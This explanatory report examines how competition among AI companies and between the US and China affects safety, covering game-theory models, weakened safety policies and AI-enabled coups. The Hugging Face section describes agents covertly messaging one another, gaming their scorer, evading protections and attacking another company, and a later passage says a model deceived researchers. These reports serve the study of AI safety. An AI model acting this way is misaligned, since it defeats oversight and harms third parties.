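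The models also represent each company as one person with one goal, but an executive may want to slow down while investors want growth and researchers want to publish. Most models leave out patients who might die during a delay. Several fix the number of competitors, though a profitable industry that slowed down would attract new companies. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety improves at a steady rate whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need access to the newest models, as Amodei argues, pacing would slow their work too, and the companies would have to go even slower to stay within the safe level.

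## What has competition done to safety at real companies?

Competition has clearly changed what AI companies promise about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that let them take fewer precautions if their rivals are careless. It is much harder to show that a company ran a weaker test or ignored a warning because a rival was close behind. A real company that skips a precaution may be racing, saving money, overconfident or badly organized, whereas the companies in game theory models have simple, known motives.

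### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Testers told the Financial Times that they now had days to examine a new model, where some had once had months, and blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. Their accounts are some of the most direct evidence that competition has reduced testing time, but the testers were anonymous. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

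That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised the same month, every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. Staff then decide whether to order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. An automated test can be quicker without being worse, but it may miss problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed.

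Companies have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests, usually called system cards or model cards. Three cases from 2025 drew complaints:

| Date | Conduct | Evidence that rivalry caused it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card | Only the timing, in a crowded market | Google called the release experimental |
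| April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | Only the timing | OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before its model card | Only the timing | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

A company that publishes the document late may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't check until the document is out, and by then many people may be using the model.

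The closest case in 2026 is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI decided on August 7 that its Astra models might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top danger level in its framework, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Less than four weeks seems quick for a model like that, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI cut a test short.

The time allowed for testing can also be a misleading measure of safety. Anthropic's first safety policy required new evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round three days late and extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A count of relaxed rules would include this change, although it may have improved the testing.

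### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 framework also says what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line. The company attached several conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
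- It must announce the change.
- It must stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards do less good once a similar model is available without them, because someone who wants help making a weapon will use the other model. That is true, but the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.1 percentage points, it can fairly call the increase small, but ten companies doing the same would add a full percentage point.

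OpenAI would have to stay more protective than its rival, so it couldn't match the worst company, but that company would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and it promised to say so if it did. Even without the clause, OpenAI's internal safety group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

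### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions to this commitment grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The commitment had therefore been conditional for 16 months when Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026, though the condition was in a footnote and many people thought the commitment was binding.

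Anthropic gave rivalry as a reason for the change, which is unusually direct evidence that it contributed. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost reported that Anthropic had blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

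But Anthropic also writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced the choice. At the time, Anthropic also gave two reasons that would have applied to a company with no competitors. Its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models were available. Some of the planned protections might also be impossible for one company to provide.

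Anthropic weakened its commitments for future models without lowering any protection it already had in place. For example, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing those models is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worried less than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive delay.

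An appendix to the current policy ties several commitments to what competitors do. The first two in the table apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
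| All close competitors can make that argument about their own models | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No required delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix. It follows from what Anthropic left out, and it describes the situation where a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The commitment in the second row resembles conditional restraint in a stag hunt, but it requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive company could prevent it from applying.

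Other revisions have no visible connection to rivals. In May 2025, the same month it first turned on its stronger protections, Anthropic exempted itself from defending against theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of users, not from stolen models. In July 2026, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive its full risk reports and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them, citing the need to protect sensitive information in a growing company. Both changes made compliance easier, which a company might want even without competitors.

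### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in.

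OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They cooperated on ways to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how that program worked. Some joined after recognizing that the attack was outside their assignment.

OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and both traits helped it cheat on a larger scale. A company with no rivals could have trained the same model and had the same problem, though competition may be one reason companies want such persistent agents.

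METR's investigation offers little evidence about haste, because its scope excluded the earliest incidents and OpenAI's own inquiry. The better source is the timeline in OpenAI's technical report:

- **Around May 26:** a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** a monitoring system raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
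- **July 5:** after agents overloaded a shared system, responders found that they had also taken control of it.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, having added some protections.
- **July 8 to 13:** agents found a way around those protections and attacked Hugging Face.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connected its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and resuming the tests within two days looks hasty. But OpenAI doesn't mention a rival's launch or a deadline. Instead, it says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

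OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. Its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company with a fixed supply of chips can do only about 83% as much of that work if it adopts the system. This gives a racing company a reason to monitor less, but OpenAI hasn't said that this was why its monitoring was incomplete.

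### Pauses, a shelved model and restricted releases

OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for its rivals to agree. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and started rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company said its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that the pause was narrower than the word suggests. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the announcement, so the pause can't have delayed customers for long.

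The August precautions weren't enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents got out of their test environment again in September, and that OpenAI paused training a second time, from September 20 to October 1. The company kept releasing products, though, and launched two smaller GPT-6 models at around the same time. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had built an offline environment for training and set its strongest models to look for ways out.

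On September 28, OpenAI also confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that during internal testing the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

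This is good evidence that a company in a race can still refuse to release a finished model. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will put safety ahead of profit, because a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of sales from a better model but stayed near the front of the race.

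There is no public sign that rivals took advantage by moving a launch forward or dropping a safeguard because OpenAI had stopped. Other companies kept releasing models that fall, but they would presumably have done so anyway. An earlier delay shows how misleading the timing can be. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that people could download and run themselves, because it wanted more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once it was out. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong downloadable model, Kimi K2, the same day, but it almost certainly hadn't built the model in response. OpenAI released its own model about three weeks later.

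Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 is a more troubling case. Less than five months later, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might have Critical hacking ability. There is no evidence that OpenAI hurried because Anthropic had held back. But Anthropic's restraint kept powerful hacking models out of general use only until OpenAI was ready to sell one. The delay was still useful if software makers used it to fix flaws.

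In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. OpenAI's pauses don't fit this very well, most likely because it faced much of the danger itself. Its agents had taken over parts of its own network and broken into another company's, and a third incident could have brought lawsuits and lost it customers. A company has selfish reasons to prevent such harm. The models of racing are mainly about harm to everyone else, and two pauses after an embarrassing hack are weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle harm to others.

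### Why the cause is hard to establish

A company without rivals would also want to release products early, because delay postpones revenue. Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for restraint in September. An executive may shorten a test to protect the share price rather than to beat a particular rival.

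Overconfidence and poor procedure can also look like racing. The staff who let the June test continue may have thought it was harmless. But competition can cause both problems, since a company that grows very fast may have new people on call and leaders too busy to read warnings. A procedural mistake therefore doesn't rule out racing as a deeper cause.

The companies' own explanations are unreliable because companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the role of competition. A company that has weakened a promise can blame competitors to make the decision sound forced. After an accident, a company has the opposite incentive, because admitting that it hurried to beat a rival could hurt it in court. Anthropic's account of its policy change and OpenAI's account of the attack could both be honest, but each also suits the company that gave it.

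Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His account is more credible because he had a commercial reason to blame OpenAI. The other incidents make OpenAI's particular mistakes less important as an explanation. They don't show that competition was the cause, because the companies also train their models in similar ways, and that alone could produce the same behavior.

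People inside the companies feel the pressure of competition. Axios reported that three days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at "maximum speed for much longer". This is strong evidence that he thought the industry was moving too fast, but it doesn't show that any company skipped a particular test.

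According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let outsiders investigate the root causes of the worst ones. To learn whether racing was among the causes, investigators would need the agents' transcripts, launch schedules, requests for more testing time and the messages in which managers refused them. They would also need the same records from periods when no rival was about to launch, to see whether managers refused just as often then.

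## Does rivalry between the United States and China justify going faster?

American officials make the same argument about China that AI companies make about one another. In September 2026, Axios quoted Bessent saying that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." On this view, superintelligence would still be built if the United States paused, but an authoritarian government would build it first.

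Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He expects AI to take over AI research and compress decades of technical progress into a few years. The leading country could use that progress to build weapons, so he thinks a lead of only a year or two might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He warns that a dictatorship with such a lead could use AI to make its rule permanent. He also argues that leading is safer, because only a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to work on alignment.

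Someone can accept this without thinking highly of the American government, as long as they think a one-party state would use the same power worse. But the argument also holds only if China is close enough to take the lead and determined to keep going if the United States slowed down, and if the leader could keep its lead and turn it into power.

### How close is China?

Nobody can precisely measure the gap between American and Chinese AI. China's leading AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, but revenue is a poor guide to how good their models are. Another way to estimate the gap is by how long ago the best American models matched the best Chinese models' current scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that assessments of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often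 wrong.

Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China because they leave out models that companies in either country haven't released. In September, for example, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Companies can also train their models to do well on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

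The scores also leave out how many chips each country has. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run ten times as many AI researchers at once. If AI is doing much of the research, that could matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

A country can also stay close behind without being able to take the lead, because it is easier to match an existing model than to invent the next one. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. If Chinese companies depend partly on copying, slower progress by American companies would slow them too. The United States would probably still lose its lead if it alone stopped for a year or two, but there is much less reason to fear a pause of a few weeks.

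### What is China aiming for?

In its 2017 national AI plan, China set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government plainly wants a world-leading AI industry, but neither document sets out a crash program to build superintelligence.

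Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

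"Almost entirely" may go too far. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba and OpenAI are both separate from their governments, but each government benefits from what its companies build. A secret program also wouldn't appear in a policy document. And a country that is behind has a reason to sound restrained, since it gains the most if the leader slows down.

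On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government wants AI for economic growth and national strength, rather than betting everything on superintelligence. Its aims could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence. Bessent's prediction that China wouldn't pause is hard to test because the United States hasn't publicly offered to pause if China does.

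### Could the leader keep its lead and use it?

The closer China is to the United States, the more plausibly it could overtake it. But if a rival can stay close behind the frontier for years, perhaps partly by copying and spying, a lead doesn't seem very durable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it didn't use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

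Aschenbrenner argues that AI will soon speed up its own development. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. The rival would get the same boost three months later, but by then the leader might have used its advantage. This is possible, and it is the main reason to take small leads seriously. But the leader would have to turn better software into working weapons within those months, and factories and armies usually take longer to change.

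If the United States took the lead, it would also have to deal with China's nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack while the United States pulls ahead, and if the United States can then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it without suffering unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

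### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the dispute as a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American policy research organization RAND. Two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from adopting it later.

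If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for disasters such as war, misuse or loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × 80, or 20. The expected payoffs are then:

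| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. When the cost is 30, each would rather keep to the baseline if its rival does too, but would still accelerate if it expected the rival to, since a payoff of 30 is better than 10. This second case is a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues argue that the countries need ways to check on each other before they can trust a joint slowdown.

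In this model, a country never holds back alone, however great the danger. Once one country accelerates, both face the full danger, so the second does not increase it by joining in. This supports Bessent's conclusion if he is right about China. But the model also implies that both countries would be better off if both held back, so a government that accepts the model should try hard to find out whether China would agree to do so.

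The result depends heavily on assuming that a second country joining the race adds no danger. In the example, if the second country's joining raised the shared harm by more than 20, that country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change what countries do. They also assume the two countries have the same aims, though they cite evidence that the United States may care more about frontier models and China more about spreading their use.

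They also let the game run for many rounds, with returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 10. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, a joint slowdown holds only if the baseline pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. If accelerating alone earns more in the meantime, which seems at least as likely, cooperation is harder still.

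### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a similar game. Each state either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, the loser gets 0. A catastrophe has a payoff of −C, where C can be much larger than 1 because extinction could be far worse than losing to a rival.

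For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

| Situation | Both race if C is | Depends on trust if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, and capability predicts the winner less reliably | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

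The last column shows the main difference from RAND's model. In the model here, a state may pause even if its rival races. In the first row, pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. But because it might still win with a safe system, pausing also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A state that considers catastrophe bad enough will accept that trade. In RAND's model, holding back alone doesn't reduce the danger, so a state gains nothing by it.

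Roussel and colleagues also model a race in which one state is ahead. Suppose the race is winner-takes-all and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause. The leader has less to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway. If the United States has a real lead, the model implies that it should be more willing than China to slow down.

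However, the model probably overstates the benefits of pausing. In its formulas, when both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, with perfect safety. That is closer to unhurried development than to a moratorium. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and would not guarantee that the eventual system is safe.

Whether states fear catastrophe enough is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues think their fear is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and several governments' safety institutes. This is decent evidence that concern spread in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence of the US government's current views, since Trump revoked the order in 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it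 is safe.

The two models are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, states race if they care mainly about winning, and within a certain range of danger, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The models differ on what a state should do when it is sure its rival won't stop.

### War, loss of control and threatened sabotage

Both models either include war in a single measure of harm or leave it out. Rendall and colleagues examine war more closely and argue that racing makes it more likely. A country's AI strength is harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and enter a confrontation that both expected to win. A faster race would also push armies to automate decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives both countries another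 reason to fight over it.

A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues have some doubts about this, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power over data centers. But they think a government might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself, which is the situation in which Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would be valuable.

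Racing also leaves less time for alignment research and makes it harder for the two countries to do that research together. Aschenbrenner would reply that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful. That helps only if the leader slows down, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. An AI that nobody controlled would be no better for Americans even if an American company had built it.

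In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to giving its owner dominance. If every country expected this, none would try for dominance. The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, could extend to attacks on data centers.

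Deterrence of this kind could restrain countries that don't trust each other at all. But each side would have to detect a dangerous project in time and agree, at least roughly, on what counted as one. Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. If they weren't, each side would have to threaten physical attacks against a nuclear power. Most governments would hesitate to attack until they were very frightened, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

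### Slowing down by as much as the lead

Amodei takes the middle position that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. For instance, if the United States is three months ahead and moves at half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead runs out after six months. A six-month lead would last a year. Anything that slows China, such as limits on chip sales, makes the lead last longer.

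This is more cautious than Bessent's position, since it treats a lead as time to use for safety. But it has practical problems. Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, so officials who dislike slowing down can always say it is too short. A country can also use the same lead only once, so the timing matters a great deal. And the lead belongs to companies that compete with one another, so if only one of them slowed down, it would fall behind its American rivals before Chinese ones.

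Amodei's rule also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States could slow down by more than its measured lead. If Chinese leaders responded with a slowdown of their own, the United States could slow down by much more. So the rule is probably best as a limit on what the United States should do without an agreement. Rivalry with China is a good reason for the United States to protect its lead and avoid a long pause alone, but not to go as fast as possible, because a lead makes people safer only if the country that holds it eventually uses it to slow down.

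### Does talk of a race help create one?

If the two countries are in a stag hunt, what they say about each other matters. When the Treasury secretary says that China will never pause, Chinese officials learn that the United States won't either, which gives them a reason to race even if they hadn't planned to. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some people in Beijing probably take such statements seriously.

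Governments have also misjudged races before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was far ahead. Much of today's lobbying about China comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter rules and government support, so their claims are worth checking.

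But rhetoric can't be the whole explanation. Chinese companies would want better models even if Americans never talked about a race, because customers pay for them. If the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, softer rhetoric wouldn't change what either country does. American policy has also been less competitive than the speeches. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. The objection is probably right that talk of a race makes cooperation harder, but nobody has shown how much of the competition it causes.

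### What did Trump and Xi agree in 2026?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments published nearly identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They said they had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

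The U.S. and Chinese statements on the dialogue are short. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. He also reported that, according to the White House, both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese text still used "AI". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

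The evidence for the November results comes more from officials' statements. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After the meeting on November 19, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on basic guardrails and that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China just beforehand.

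The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switched the system on. In 2024, Xi and Biden made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

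The two governments have also wanted different things from such talks. For their 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while American officials wanted to manage particular risks.

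A working incident channel would still be useful. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control, as OpenAI's agents did, a prompt warning could help American companies defend themselves and might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But the channel wouldn't let either country check how fast the other was moving. Judging by both models, a joint slowdown would need that. China has shown in the talks that it will discuss AI safety with the United States, but the talks haven't tested Bessent's claim that it would refuse to pause.

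## What restrains the people who run AI companies?

The case for beating China to superintelligence assumes that Americans would use it better than a one-party state would, but that depends on which Americans control it. In most industries, a reckless chief executive can waste investors' money and sometimes hurt customers or workers, but the courts, the police and competitors remain as checks on the company. The leaders of frontier AI companies may come to control a technology that could make some of those checks easier to ignore.

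### How AI could replace the people a leader depends on

As Buterin pointed out, rulers depend on the cooperation of other people, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if a leader no longer needed that cooperation. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they describe three dangers:

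- AI could do the work of officials, analysts and eventually soldiers. If these systems obey one person, nobody is left in a position to refuse.
- Someone who trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve its users while working for that person. The model might then pass the loyalty on to later models that it helps to build.
- A company's leaders could keep its strongest models for themselves and so have abilities that nobody else has.

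Davidson and his colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. A head of state is the more obvious threat because he or she already commands an army. But a company's leaders could help a head of state carry out a coup, or could secretly make an AI system loyal to themselves before the government bought it.

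Competition is one reason to doubt this, since rivals and governments could use other companies' models against anyone trying to seize power, much as Verdon hopes. That protection lasts only while the companies have similarly capable models. If recursive self-improvement let one company pull far ahead, its competitors' models might be little use against it.

Governments also have far more physical power than companies. They can arrest an executive or cut off a data center's electricity. A coup by a company acting alone is therefore hard to imagine, but that power offers no protection against a president who uses the company's AI to get around the army and the courts.

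Someone trying to seize power with AI would still need people to run power plants and repair chips, and nobody has enough capable robots to hold a city. The AI might also refuse to help, or keep the power for itself. A usurper who replaced human helpers with AI would have few people left to check whether it was really obedient, which makes the plan a bad gamble, though someone overconfident might still try it.

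For these reasons, it's very unlikely that anyone at an AI company could take over a country in 2026. That doesn't justify waiting, though, because it's much easier to change who controls a company before its AI is powerful enough for a takeover. Davidson and his colleagues want companies to train models to refuse to help with a power grab, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest models among several independent groups. A chief executive who intended to misuse a model would have good reason to resist all three measures, so someone else in or around the company needs the power to require them.

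One person could do great harm by deciding to release a dangerous model, even without planning a coup or having bad intentions. To test whether a company's structure would restrain that person, it helps to ask who can remove the chief executive, who can stop a release, and who would learn of a problem in time to do either.

### Why OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to vote on who ran it. When its leaders added a for-profit arm in 2019, they kept it under the control of the nonprofit's board, whose duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. They later warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

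On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company. Few chief executives of valuable companies have faced a board with so much legal freedom to fire them.

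But OpenAI's employees had shares in the for-profit arm. A planned sale, which was in doubt without Altman, would have let them cash in some of these at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.001% stake was worth about $860,000.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, so employees who quit would still have had work. More than 700 of OpenAI's approximately 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his removal, following the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

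The directors kept their legal power and could have refused to leave, but they would have been running a company with hardly any staff, an unhappy main supplier and no obvious source of money. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but frontier AI is so expensive that its funders have influence even without one.

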